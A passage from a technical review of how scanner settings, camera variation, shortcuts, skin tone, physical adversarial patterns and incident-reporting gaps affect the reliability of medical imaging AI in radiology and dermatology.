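Experiments with phantoms can show how scan settings affect an AI's output. *Inconsistency of AI in intracranial aneurysm detection with varying dose* reports that triage software classified 9 of 126 CT scans of a phantom with aneurysms as negative as the dose and reconstruction varied. *Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings* (2026) describes a similar test on an artificial breast. At normal clinical settings, the AI's risk score averaged 42 with a standard deviation of 9. If that spread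 comes from repeated images, a check based on a single image could miss a drift of several points.

These experiments vary the settings on purpose, whereas a miscalibrated machine produces wrong values at settings that look normal. No published field study appears to trace a change in a diagnostic model's output to a miscalibrated scanner. Such faults may rarely matter, or hospitals may not connect them with the AI's errors.

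### MRI scanners and protocols

MRI is more prone to such shifts because its brightness values have no fixed scale. In *The reliability of a deep learning model in clinical out-of-distribution MRI data*, Mårtensson, Ferreira and colleagues (2019) studied AVRA, a network that rates, from 0 to 4, shrinkage around the hippocampus, a sign of dementia. A single neuroradiologist had rated all 3,117 scans, so differences in labelling between hospitals could not distort the results.

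The researchers first trained AVRA only on ADNI, a research collection with standardised scanning, and then replaced some of those scans with others, mostly from clinics. They kept the number of training scans and the mix of ratings the same. The table gives AVRA's agreement with the neuroradiologist as a weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Neither clinic in the table contributed training scans.

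| Test scans | Trained on ADNI only | Trained on the wider mix |
|---|---|---|
| ADNI | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Clinic 1 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| Clinic 2 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

A developer who tested the first version only at clinic 2 would have concluded that it worked well elsewhere. Each clinic used one 3-tesla scanner, so field strength does not explain the difference, but tissue contrast at clinic 1 was visibly different from that in the training scans. AVRA's ratings there were consistently too low, much like the scores on the Philips mammograms.

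Mårtensson and colleagues also had scans of 12 people who were each scanned twice on three Siemens scanners in one day. AVRA's ratings hardly varied between repeat scans on the same machine, but for some people the ratings from the 3-tesla scanner differed from those from the two 1.5-tesla scanners. Their brains had not changed during the day, so the difference must have come from the scanner or its protocol.

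Even a matching protocol does not guarantee similar images. *Deep-learning segmentation of the substantia nigra from multiparametric MRI* describes a network that outlines a small midbrain structure affected by Parkinson's disease. The network worked on Norwegian scans, but its mean Dice score was 0.007 on 27 Canadian scans made with an essentially identical protocol on a different scanner. A second network, trained on several types of MRI image, scored 0.44 on the Canadian scans. The Canadian images had stronger uneven shading. Mielcarz and colleagues had found simulated shading among the least harmful artefacts for brain outlines, so their simulation would have been a poor guide to this task.

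### Networks that recognise the hospital

A model can also fail at a new hospital because it learned to recognise the hospitals its training images came from. *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. A network trained to identify an X-ray's source was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images.

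Knowing whether an image came from Mount Sinai or NIH helps predict pneumonia, which the labels recorded in 34.2% of Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of NIH images. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking at the lungs, gives an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on both collections to detect pneumonia had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

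Zech and colleagues tested whether prevalence was responsible by drawing equal numbers of patients from the two sources and varying only how common pneumonia was at each. When prevalence was equal, the network performed about as well in Indiana as on new images from its training sources. When prevalence differed tenfold, its AUC rose on images from those sources but not on those from Indiana.

Adversarial training does not necessarily remove such a shortcut. The letters that mark the patient's left or right side were among the features that helped identify the hospital. They are large and bright, so a change of 4/255 cannot erase them. Such a letter can be what Mouton and colleagues call a robust feature, so an attack-resistant network could still depend on it.

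### What a difference between sites leaves unexplained

The fall in Indiana has several possible causes. The patients differed in age and illness. Different programs labelled the NIH and Mount Sinai images from radiologists' reports, while people labelled the Indiana images by hand. Castro and colleagues call a difference in how people assign labels "annotation shift", and they use "manifestation shift" for cases where the same disease looks different in the anatomy of two groups of patients. Adjusting the images to look alike would not correct either kind of shift.

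The studies differ in how much they can isolate:

| Comparison | What stayed the same | What could not be separated |
|---|---|---|
| Grampian, before and after the upgrade | Region, machine model, version of Mia | The upgrade's individual enhancements |
| Twelve people on three MRI scanners | The patients | Scanner, field strength, protocol |
| Three machines in Switzerland | Screening programme, AI version | Machine, screening site |
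| Mia on four manufacturers' machines | AI version | Manufacturer, site, country |
| Chest X-rays in Indiana | The trained network | Equipment, patients, labelling |

Statistical adjustment helps only with recorded causes. In *The silent trial*, a model for kidney obstruction in children performed much worse when researchers ran it on new patients without showing doctors the results. The new patients were younger, more of them had an obstructed right kidney, and their images looked different even after identical preprocessing. Adding age and kidney side to the model improved AUC only slightly. The image differences may have been the main problem, but the comparison could not prove it.

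A hospital can get better evidence by planning ahead. It could scan a few volunteers on both the old and new MRI machines, or save raw mammography data and process it with both versions of the software. Either would give pairs of images from the same people, and the difference in the model's scores would measure the effect of the change in scanner or software.

### Detecting and correcting a shift

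Some equipment changes stop a model from working at all. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 of its own radiology algorithms, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. When the clinic introduced photon-counting CT scanners, a program that outlines arteries in the head and neck began to fail often because the new scanners could produce larger images and thinner slices than it could handle. When it failed, staff had to draw the outlines from scratch, which took a median of 44 minutes instead of 19. Another program stopped receiving images because someone had changed the description of an MRI series.

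Failures like these are easy to count, but a shift in scores is harder to spot because the program still returns a plausible answer and confirmed diagnoses may take years to arrive. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes current monitoring as largely manual and reactive, and often dependent on those diagnoses.

Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, propose a correction that needs only the model's scores. It replaces each score s from the new scanner with

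$$s' = F_{\text{ref}}^{-1}\big(F_{\text{new}}(s)\big)$$

where F_new(s) is the share of the new scanner's scores at or below s, and F_ref is the same function for a reference scanner. A score that exceeds 90% of the new scanner's scores becomes the score that exceeds 90% of the reference scores. The order of the patients stays the same, so the AUC does too.

The researchers tested the correction method on a mammography network with a threshold set for Hologic images. On images from an IMS Giotto machine, the network ranked cancers well, but its sensitivity plus specificity exceeded 100% by only 29.5 points. The correction raised that margin to 65.1 points. When the researchers sharpened the images to simulate a software upgrade, the balance between sensitivity and specificity shifted immediately, and the correction soon restored it.

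The method worked with about 250 examinations and did not need their diagnoses. Kheiron's first recalibration in Grampian used 200 confirmed cancers, which would take about 25,000 examinations to collect at the local detection rate. Several of the method's developers worked at Kheiron, which had a clear use for it.

The correction assumes that disease is equally common on both scanners. It forces the model to flag the same share of patients on each, so if a clinic starts seeing sicker patients, the correction will wrongly remove the resulting rise in scores. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) notes that the same calculation can detect a change in prevalence, so a mismatch in scores is not enough to tell whether the scanner or the patients changed. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore suggest waiting a few days between detecting a mismatch and correcting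 it, so that staff can check whether the patients have changed. The method also cannot help if a new scanner makes the model rank patients less accurately, as may have happened with the Philips mammograms.

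## Dermatology: photographs without a calibrated detector

A breast screening programme can look up which machine and software version produced each mammogram and set a separate threshold for each combination. This is rarely possible with skin images. A mole-checking app may receive pictures from hundreds of phone models, taken in daylight or under a lamp, at whatever distance and angle the user chooses.

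A blue value of 130 in a skin photograph depends on the skin, the lamp, the exposure and the phone's estimate of the lamp's colour. Checking the photograph's colours the way a technologist checks a CT scanner against water requires a colour chart in the picture.

### What epsilon covers in a photograph

Cameras compensate for coloured light by multiplying the brightness of red, green and blue by separate factors, an adjustment called white balance. The values in the file rise roughly as the light's intensity to the power 1/2.2. If the camera multiplies a channel's intensity by g, a stored value v therefore becomes

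$$v' = v\, g^{1/2.2}$$

A pixel of light skin might have values of 200 for red, 150 for green and 130 for blue. Raising the intensity of the red light by only 9% adds 8 to the red value, the most an 8/255 bound allows.

The next table applies the formula to four ordinary differences between photographs. Colour temperature, in kelvin (K), describes the light the camera corrects for, and a lower setting makes the picture bluer.

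| Difference between photographs | Largest change to this pixel |
|---|---|
| White balance set to 5,000 K instead of 5,500 K | 8 levels (blue) |
| White balance set to 5,000 K instead of 6,500 K | 21 levels (blue) |
| Exposure a third of a stop brighter (26% more light) | 22 levels (red) |
| Edge of a dark brown mole moves across the pixel | About 100 levels (red) |

For this pixel, a white-balance difference of about 500 K produces a change of 8/255. Brighter pixels change more, so the same difference would put most photographs outside the bound. A dermatologist compares a mole with the skin around it, so a mild tint across the whole photograph would rarely change the diagnosis. A strong tint might, because redness and blue-grey areas are diagnostic signs.

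An attack can change every pixel separately, but white balance depends on only a few numbers, so an evaluator can search the plausible colour settings for ones that change a model's answer. Healio's *Researchers find flaws in convolutional neural networks for melanoma diagnosis* (2020) describes a letter in which Xinyi Du-Harpur and colleagues at King's College London reported changes in colour balance and rotation that made a melanoma classifier wrong. They saw similar weaknesses after retraining it on different data, and called both kinds of change adversarial attacks.

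The label fits in that the researchers chose the changes for their harmful effect, but a tint or a rotation, unlike pixel-by-pixel noise, can easily arise by accident. The researchers also found that accuracy differed between pictures from an iPhone, a Samsung device and a digital camera, and thought colour balance might explain part of the difference.

### Two photographs of the same mole

Clinics often photograph a mole several times in one visit, so researchers can study real rather than simulated variation. *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness* (Young, Fernandez and colleagues, 2021) used such photographs to test networks that distinguish melanomas from ordinary moles. The networks had matched or beaten dermatologists on standard image collections. The team set the decision threshold so that the main network would catch as many melanomas as dermatologists did.

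For 24 of 79 lesions (30%) from a veterans' teledermatology service, the network's answer changed between photographs of the same lesion. Some of these photographs looked nearly identical. Others may have differed more, because clinics usually vary the angle and magnification, so the 30% can't be attributed to slight camera movements alone. It still directly measures how often routine photography changes the answer.

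The researchers also rotated and mirrored single photographs and altered their brightness and contrast. At least one of these edits changed the answer for 16 of 101 lesions in the same collection, and for 6.5% to 22% across all the test collections. The median change in the predicted probability of melanoma was only 0.014, so many of the affected lesions probably lay close to the threshold. Each lesion was tested with several edits, so the chance that any single edit changes the answer is lower than these figures.

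The network's training had already included edits of the same kinds, so training on a type of variation does not guarantee that a model will handle it. Averaging the network's answers over several edited copies of an image did not improve its AUC. The network's confidence was not a reliable warning either, since it implied 90.7% accuracy on the teledermatology images and the actual accuracy was 77.2%.

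Researchers can repeat the test on other models using the ISIC Archive's *Repeated Dermoscopic Images of Melanocytic Lesions*. The dataset comes from a study of two commercial networks and contains 117 series of five dermoscopic images, covering 116 lesions on 66 patients.

Simulated changes allow a larger test but may not represent these real differences well. *A benchmark for neural network robustness in skin cancer classification* (Maron, Schlager and colleagues, 2021) presents a dermoscopy benchmark modeled on general corruption benchmarks. It starts with 319 biopsy-verified images, 194 of melanomas and 125 of ordinary moles. One altered version tests performance on low-quality images, and another tests whether answers stay stable as an image changes slightly. The team keeps the correct diagnoses private, so developers cannot tune a model to them. All four network designs they tested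 were susceptible to both kinds of change.

*Robustness of convolutional neural networks in recognition of pigmented skin lesions* (2021) tested three methods of making networks more stable. All three helped somewhat without reducing performance, but the gains were larger on artificially altered images and only minor on naturally varying ones. Taori and colleagues had found the same pattern with everyday photographs.

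### Ink marks and colour charts

Objects in a photograph can affect a model more than image quality does. Surgeons often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before removing it. Winkler and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, photographed 130 lesions with and without this ink, then cropped the marked images to remove the ink. They tested a network approved as a medical device in Europe on all three versions.

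| | No ink | Ink | Ink cropped out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless moles wrongly flagged, of 107 | 17 | 58 | 3 |
| Melanomas found, of 23 | 22 | 23 | 23 |
| AUC | 0.969 | 0.922 | 0.993 |

The ink more than tripled the false alarms, although the network still ranked the lesions well. As with the mammography software in Grampian, most of the loss in performance came from scores rising past a fixed threshold. Differences between patients cannot explain the rise, because the same lesions appeared in every version. Winkler and colleagues suspect that the network learned to associate ink with melanoma because ink was more common on melanomas in the training images. Cropping the images gave better results than leaving the skin unmarked, so framing also seems to matter.

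Shortcuts can make a network miss cancer as well as raise false alarms that lead to unnecessary biopsies. In the ISIC collection, a large public archive of skin images, elliptical colour charts appear beside benign lesions but not malignant ones. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) pasted these charts into malignant images that their network had classified correctly. The network then classified 69.5% of them as benign. Putting a colour chart in every picture to correct for poor colour calibration could therefore be dangerous with such a model.

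An attack limited to 8/255 per pixel cannot draw or erase a violet line on pale skin. An evaluator can find a model's sensitivity to such marks much more easily by marking some moles or pasting marks into existing images.

### Differences in who is in the data

All of these tests alter images of patients already in the test set, so they cannot show how a model performs on people who are missing from it. Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) studied that problem in *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, using 656 photographs of lesions biopsied at Stanford between 2010 and 2020.

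They classified patients by Fitzpatrick skin type, a clinical scale from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). For a fair comparison, they matched each lesion on dark skin (types V and VI) with one on light skin (types I and II), where possible with the same diagnosis and from a patient of the same sex and similar age. They also tried to match photographs taken within three years of each other, because phone cameras had improved over the decade. Clinic staff had usually taken the pictures with a clinic phone from about six inches away. Three dermatologists rated the pictures' quality, and their ratings did not differ significantly between the two groups.

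The table gives AUCs for telling malignant from benign lesions. ModelDerm was available online, while DeepDerm and HAM10000 were networks trained on previously described data. The researchers could retrain only the last two.

| | ModelDerm | DeepDerm | HAM10000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test images | 0.93–0.94 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| All Stanford images | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Common diseases only | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
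| Light skin | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Dark skin | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Light skin, after retraining | — | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Dark skin, after retraining | — | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The drop from the first row to the second has several causes. The Stanford set includes uncommon diseases, and clinicians had found every lesion suspicious enough to biopsy. The HAM10000 network was trained only on dermoscopic images, so ordinary photographs also differed from its training data in how they were taken. It labelled most lesions benign, partly because its threshold did not suit the new images.

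The gap between light and dark skin is easier to interpret because the matching removes many of these differences. With fewer than 50 cancers in each group, an AUC has a standard error of about 0.05, so chance could explain part of the smaller gaps. The differences in sensitivity are harder to attribute to chance. DeepDerm found about 34 of 49 cancers on light skin but only 11 of 48 on dark skin, and ModelDerm found 20 and 6.

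Retraining on the Stanford images closed the gap for both networks. Training methods designed to make DeepDerm fairer across groups did not, which supports the researchers' view that the main problem was a lack of varied training data. However, ModelDerm's gap disappeared when they considered only common diseases, so the effect of skin tone varies across models and diagnoses.

The camera may still contribute. Daneshjou and colleagues note that colour balancing can be biased and that redness is harder to photograph on dark skin, so problems with the photograph can affect one group of patients more than another even when everyone uses the same phone. Dermatologists judging the photographs also detected a smaller share of cancers on dark skin (59%) than on light skin (72%). A model trained on labels based on such judgements could reproduce their errors.

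Accuracy under attack would not expose this gap, because an attack makes only small changes to images already in the test set. The light skin pixel in the earlier example had a red value of 200. On a darker-skinned patient it might be 110, and that difference is more than ten times the usual bound. Recolouring the image would not produce a realistic substitute either, because the contrast between lesion and skin would also differ. If only 5% of test images show dark skin, a model that is right on 50% of those images and 90% of the rest still has an overall accuracy of 88%, so an evaluator has to report accuracy separately for each group.

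Later research suggests that the problem is general, though its causes remain hard to separate. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* (2025), which pooled earlier studies, estimates that AUC is 0.07 lower on darker skin. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (2026) notes that it is often impossible to tell from a study whether apparent differences come from pigmentation, lesion mix, body site, imaging or patient selection. Photographing the same lesions with several phones would isolate the effect of the camera, while photographing matched groups of patients with one phone, much as Daneshjou and colleagues did, comes closer to isolating the effect of differences between patients.

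### When patients take the pictures

The pooled estimates in *Equity and Generalizability* also show accuracy falling from specialist clinics to smartphone settings, where it was lowest. Cameras and lighting probably contribute, and users' choice of which lesions to photograph may too. Making a model more robust to image changes would not help it find melanomas that users never photograph.

Studies of skin cancer apps have often not tested how users choose and photograph lesions themselves. *Algorithm based smartphone apps to assess risk of skin cancer in adults* (2020), a systematic review, found nine studies of six apps. Clinicians had selected the lesions and taken the pictures, and the apps could not evaluate a high proportion of the images. Accuracy on the remaining images overstates how useful an app would be to someone at home with a blurred photograph.

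Evidence on current apps is still limited. Dermatology Times' *EADV Review Reveals Gaps in Safety, Privacy, and Validation for Dermatology Apps* describes a European review of 420 dermatology apps, 12% of which used AI. A 2026 update identified 38 AI tools for detecting skin cancer. Only 20% of the apps had links to research indexed in PubMed, according to Dermatology Times' *EADV Review Finds Major Safety and Transparency Gaps* (2026).

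People can also upload a skin photograph to a general-purpose AI model. *From ABCD to AI* (April 2026) tested several of these models for melanoma screening, including Grok 4 and Gemini 3, both since superseded. With AUCs from 0.745 to 0.798, the models could partly separate melanomas from harmless lesions. Specificity reached 94.0%, but the highest sensitivity was 52.0%, so even the most sensitive model missed almost half of the melanomas. A lower threshold might catch some of these but would cause more false alarms. *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* (2025) cites a test of the older ChatGPT-4o on 324 biopsy-confirmed images, in which melanoma detection was significantly less accurate on darker skin.

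### Attackers who hold the camera

Many telemedicine patients choose the mole, the lighting and the picture they send, whereas radiology patients rarely handle their own image files. This makes tampering easier, and it doesn't require editing the file. Oda and Takemoto (2025), in *Mobile applications for skin cancer detection are vulnerable*, put a transparent film with a computed pattern over the camera lens and tested three publicly available apps without access to their internals. Each app misclassified between 50% and 80% of melanoma images.

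These figures overstate the attack's effect because they include mistakes the apps would have made anyway. For two of the apps, one wrong answer in up to three attempts counted as a failure. The camera also photographed lesions on a monitor instead of a patient's skin. Still, the experiment shows that an attack through a physical lens can fool a working app, which tests on digital files don't establish.

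Oda and Takemoto also compared computed patterns with random ones of the same kind, using networks they had trained themselves. The best computed patterns caused error rates of 83% to 95% on most of the other networks. With random patterns, error rates were 15% to 25%, close to the networks' ordinary rates. A few accidental marks on a lens may therefore do little harm, but a greasy lens also blurs the picture, and they did not test blur in this comparison.

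A digital signature would not detect the film, because the film's pattern alters the light before the camera records the image. Signatures are therefore a weaker defence here than on a hospital network. *AI in Dermato-Oncology* (2026) considers another attack, prompt injection, for models that accept text as well as images. The attacker supplies text meant to steer the model's answer.

Access to the image alone does not give patients a motive to tamper with it. A person checking their own mole wants the right answer. A dermatoscope in a clinic is no easier to tamper with unnoticed than other hospital equipment. A false alarm might get a patient an earlier appointment, but the dermatologist would examine the real mole. Even where an insurer acts on the picture alone, photographing somebody else's mole is easier than tampering with the image.

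Taking more pictures may be easier still. Suppose the app has a 10% chance of calling each photograph of a melanoma benign. If the errors were independent, seven photographs would give a 52% chance of at least one benign result. Repeated pictures of one mole tend to share errors, so the real chance would usually be lower. But a worried user who keeps taking pictures until the app gives a reassuring answer runs the same risk of a false benign result without intending fraud.

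## Incident reports and recalls

Regulators mostly learn of a failure when somebody notices it and files a report, whereas researchers who study scanners and cameras look for failures. In the United States, these reports go to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which publishes them in its MAUDE database. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*). Doctors and patients can also file reports voluntarily.

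### What the 82% figure counts

In *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues warn that attackers could feed false data to medical AI. They cite an earlier analysis of FDA reports that attributed 82% of events to problems with data input, then discuss research on adversarial examples. The breakdown of that figure supports neither their warning nor a similar one about noisy scanners.

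The analysis covered 266 events reported between 2015 and October 2021. They involved 25 devices that the researchers had confirmed used machine learning. These were the main contributing problems:

| Problem | Events | Share of all 266 |
|---|---|---|
| Device captured no data | 203 | 76% |
| Device captured data with errors or artefacts | 15 | 6% |
| Algorithm gave a wrong or inaccurate result | 25 | 9% |
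| People used the device wrongly or for the wrong purpose | 18 | 7% |

The 82% is the sum of the first two rows. Most of the 203 events in the first row were mechanical faults and similar breakdowns, such as a scanner arm that moved by itself, an overheated part or a scan that stopped halfway. One mammography model accounted for 184 of the 266 reports. If all 184 concerned data input, the share of data input problems among the remaining 82 reports would be 41%.

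When a scanner produces no image, a diagnostic model has nothing to misread, but the fault can still hurt someone. Of the 43 events with actual harm, 23 involved extra X-ray exposure, usually because staff had to repeat a scan. Making the model more robust to noise or attacks would not have prevented that exposure.

Only the 15 events in the second row resemble the image problems that robustness tests address, and at least three of those concerned blood-oxygen readings, not images. The others included artefacts, images with parts cut off, and scans on which a known lesion barely showed. The reports often described the repair rather than the cause. According to some, recalibrating the device solved the problem, so a few events may have involved miscalibration. The reports do not show that miscalibration made a model give a wrong diagnosis.

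The categories also overlap. The reports rarely contain enough information to trace a wrong result to its source, so an "algorithm error" may have started with a poor image. In one case, a user had replaced an ultrasound machine's standard settings, and the scan did not reveal a leaking heart valve. The patient was treated late and died, although nobody knows how much the delay contributed. The analysis classified this as a use problem, but a change of settings can also be an acquisition shift.

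Problems with how people used the device led to harm about four times as often as problems with the device itself (10 of 18 events, or 56%, compared with 13%). In five of the events involving use, people having a heart attack got a normal result from a home heart monitor that could detect irregular rhythms but not heart attacks. People may be less likely to report a mistake in using a device if it hurt nobody, which could explain part of the difference. The figures cover only reported events, so the risk per use could be quite different.

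### Later counts and different devices

The number of reports depends heavily on which devices researchers include. Mitra and colleagues counted more than 1,460 reports from 2015 to 2024, and Babic and colleagues counted 943 from 2010 to 2023.

| Reports analysed | Largest groups |
|---|---|
| 266 | One mammography model (184) |
| 943 | A system that identifies microbes (319) and a blood glucose monitor (275) |
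| More than 1,460 | Any device with the problem "Poor Quality Image" (421) |

Neither of the two products that dominate the second set analyzes medical images. Babic and colleagues state that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports, but the four most-reported product types in their table account for 82%.

The 421 reports of poor images are weaker evidence that degradation is common than they appear, because the label does not specify whether an image was noisy, blurred or incomplete, or whether a model then misread it. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* found that 399 of the 1,614 entries on the FDA's list of AI devices were imaging systems, such as CT and ultrasound scanners. The AI in these machines typically reconstructs the image, reduces noise, positions the patient or takes measurements. A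 poor image from such a scanner counts as an AI device event even if no diagnostic model analyses it. The AI may even have caused some of the poor images, since neural networks can introduce artefacts during reconstruction.

One report that Mitra and colleagues cite does attribute possible false negatives to image quality and uncertain anatomy. It concerns HeartFlow, software that estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan. Babic and colleagues describe another HeartFlow false negative, which the manufacturer traced to a mistake by one of its analysts. A false negative alone therefore does not identify its cause.

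### What recalls add

In a recall, a manufacturer corrects a product or removes it from use, so a recall usually indicates a more definite problem than a single report does. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices authorised up to August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, half within 458 days of authorisation.

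| Type of device | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical performance study | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No clinical performance study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information about a study | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
| Software only | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

Devices without evidence from a clinical study were about three times as likely to have been recalled. After the researchers adjusted for other characteristics, including whether the device contained hardware, the estimated recall rate for devices with no information about a study was 1.39 times that of devices with one (95% credible interval 0.84 to 3.52). For a typical device with no reported problems, the estimated chance of recall within a year was 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one. The model is designed to shrink weak effects towards zero, so the true difference could be larger,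 but the data are also compatible with no difference.

Ren and colleagues recorded the kinds of problem reported for each device but not the reasons for recalls, so their data don't establish their conclusion that problems of use most often triggered recalls. Among the recalled devices, 12 had reported problems of use, 11 had software problems and 10 had faulty output, and one device could have all three. Among all 903 devices, more had software problems (38) than problems of use (31).

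A study led by Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University classified causes differently and found a different leading cause. According to MedTech Dive, it identified 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 AI devices, most commonly because of diagnostic or measurement errors, followed by delays or loss of function. Ren and colleagues suggest that some use problems arise when a hospital uses a device in conditions unlike those it was designed for. If so, both the "use" and "diagnostic error" categories could include failures caused by distribution shift.

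Some recalls do involve faulty images. Mitra and colleagues list one affecting 828 CT scanners, whose software could produce artefacts or mislabel an image's orientation. A model that receives a mislabelled scan may confuse the patient's left and right. An adversarial test that limits each pixel's change to 4/255 doesn't cover that error, but an evaluator can reproduce it by flipping the image, as researchers did in the bone-age stress test.

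### Whether the codes could record an attack or a shift

The person filing a report chooses standard codes to describe what happened. An FDA page archived in 2022 lists seven types of code, including one for the device problem and another for the findings of an investigation into its cause. The device-problem codes follow an international system maintained by IMDRF, a forum of regulators. The system describes malfunctions, deterioration and failures (IMDRF, 2024).

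A hospital that discovered an attack could report it under FDA code 2899. CISMeF's *Computer System Security Problem*, an entry in a French medical catalogue, gives the FDA's definition of the code, which covers unauthorised access to a software system, or modification of it, that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of programs, data or the device. A scan secretly altered on a hospital network would fit. A patterned film over a phone's lens might not, because the attacker doesn't access or modify the software.

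None of the 13 most common problem codes that Mitra and colleagues list concerns security. The least common of these had only three reports, so the database could still contain a few about security. Mitra and colleagues also mention two recalls over security weaknesses, but both involved insulin pumps that an unauthorised person might have been able to control. None of these analyses describes a report of someone deliberately perturbing an image.

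Distribution shift is harder to record. Babic and colleagues point out that a change in a model's inputs is not an adverse event under the FDA's rules, so there is no way to report it through the system. Their examples are mainly changes in patients, but the same problem applies to a new scanner or a software upgrade. A hospital could report a resulting missed diagnosis as a false negative, but the report would identify the shift only if someone had investigated and described it.

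Many such errors also cannot be detected from a single case. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of disease, but only 30 have it. The model is badly wrong about the group, but a report about any one patient cannot show this, because about one in five patients would be healthy even if the model's estimates were accurate.

Babic and colleagues make a similar point about stability, by which they mean that similar patients should get similar results. In mathematical terms, a model f is stable if

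$$|f(x)-f(x')| \le K\,d(x,x')$$

where d measures the difference between two inputs and K limits how fast the output may change. An adversarial perturbation can expose a failure of stability, and so can two photographs of the same mole. Both require a comparison, whereas an incident report normally describes one result for one patient. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers check stability themselves, partly by searching for attacks, and report their findings every three months.

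### Errors that nobody reports

For an error to reach the database, someone has to notice it, connect it with the device and file a report. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* notes that staff may not realise that a device was involved, may not know how to report the error, or may work in a place where people rarely report anything.

These obstacles can make the rarer of two problems appear more common. In a hypothetical case, scanners break down 100 times and software misses 1,000 cancers. If staff notice every breakdown and report half of them, the database receives 50 reports. If they connect 5% of the missed cancers with the software and report a tenth of those, it receives five. Breakdowns would then seem ten times as common as missed cancers, when they are actually a tenth as common.

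Ren and colleagues' results suggest that the records are incomplete. They searched MAUDE and safety notices from 18 European countries but found no matching report or notice for 22 of the 43 devices that manufacturers had recalled. Some reports or notices may exist under another product name.

Reports are especially scarce for software that only interprets images. Hardian Health's *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?* found no adverse events or recalls for 244 stand-alone AI products, including software that detects cancers and fractures. The count may not be exact, since Babic and colleagues list two reports for triage software, a category in which Hardian Health counted none. But the published error rates of such products make it implausible that they made almost no mistakes. Hardian Health, a regulatory consultancy, reasonably concludes that neither users nor manufacturers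 are reporting these mistakes.

A device can also have many reports because its manufacturer looks for errors. Hardian Health found 137 reports in HeartFlow's category and credits the manufacturer with regularly reviewing its own results and reporting possible false negatives. A competitor that never checked its results could have a worse product and no reports. The database also doesn't record how often people use each device, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from the number of reports.

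Missing details make it even harder to connect an error with a change in equipment. In the reports that Babic and colleagues studied, the location field was always empty or uninformative, and 32% had no event date. Without a date, an investigator cannot tell whether an error came before or after an upgrade. The AI may also have changed. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) cites an analysis in which 44.9% of radiology AI devices had received software updates.

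In April 2026 the FDA refused to exempt certain radiology AI products from review before sale. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* lists the limits of monitoring after a device's release among the agency's reasons.

A lack of reports is weak evidence that attacks or acquisition shifts are rare. For example, a cancer missed because a mammography software upgrade shifted the images looks like any other missed cancer. Researchers have found acquisition shifts by re-examining stored images and scores, but there is no comparable evidence of attacks.

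## Choosing perturbations and epsilon for an evaluation

Incident reports rarely identify the image change behind an error, so an evaluator has to decide in advance which changes to test, and the choice depends on the purpose of the test. A security test needs to cover changes an attacker could make unnoticed, and a reliability test those that a hospital's equipment actually produces. An evaluator may also just want to measure how much an image has to change to alter the model's answer.

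### How preprocessing changes epsilon

Attack software usually alters the numbers that enter the network, while a scanner fault alters the numbers in the image file. Preprocessing determines how the two compare. If it multiplies each stored value by a and then adds a constant, a change of ε at the network's input corresponds to a change in the file of

$$\varepsilon_{\text{file}} = \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{input}}}{|a|}$$

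If preprocessing maps a CT window of width W to the range 0 to 1, a is 1/W, which gives the earlier conversion to Hounsfield units (HU). If the range is −1 to 1, a is 2/W, and the same ε corresponds to half as many HU.

Min-max normalisation rescales each image between its own darkest and brightest values, so the same epsilon allows a different change in raw intensity from patient to patient. In an MRI volume with values from 0 to 1,000, an epsilon of 8/255 allows each voxel to change by about 31 units. In a second patient's volume, where a single bright voxel raises the maximum to 4,000, it allows about 125. A study that reports only "8/255" omits this fourfold difference.

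Z-score normalisation subtracts the image's mean and divides by its standard deviation. An ε of 0.02 then equals 6 HU in a scan with a standard deviation of 300 HU, and 10 HU in one with 500. If the software calculates the mean and standard deviation separately for each scan, normalisation also cancels any uniform offset or gain error, except where a window has clipped the values. A 5 HU calibration offset would then never reach the network, so adding 5 HU after normalisation would test a change that the fault can't cause.

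The effect of resampling on a perturbation depends on the perturbation's spatial pattern. Suppose the software halves a slice's width and height by averaging each block of four pixels. A uniform offset passes through unchanged, white noise loses half its standard deviation, and a pixel-by-pixel checkerboard disappears. An attack computed at the smaller size can still work if the attacker copies each pixel's change to all four pixels in the corresponding block of the original.

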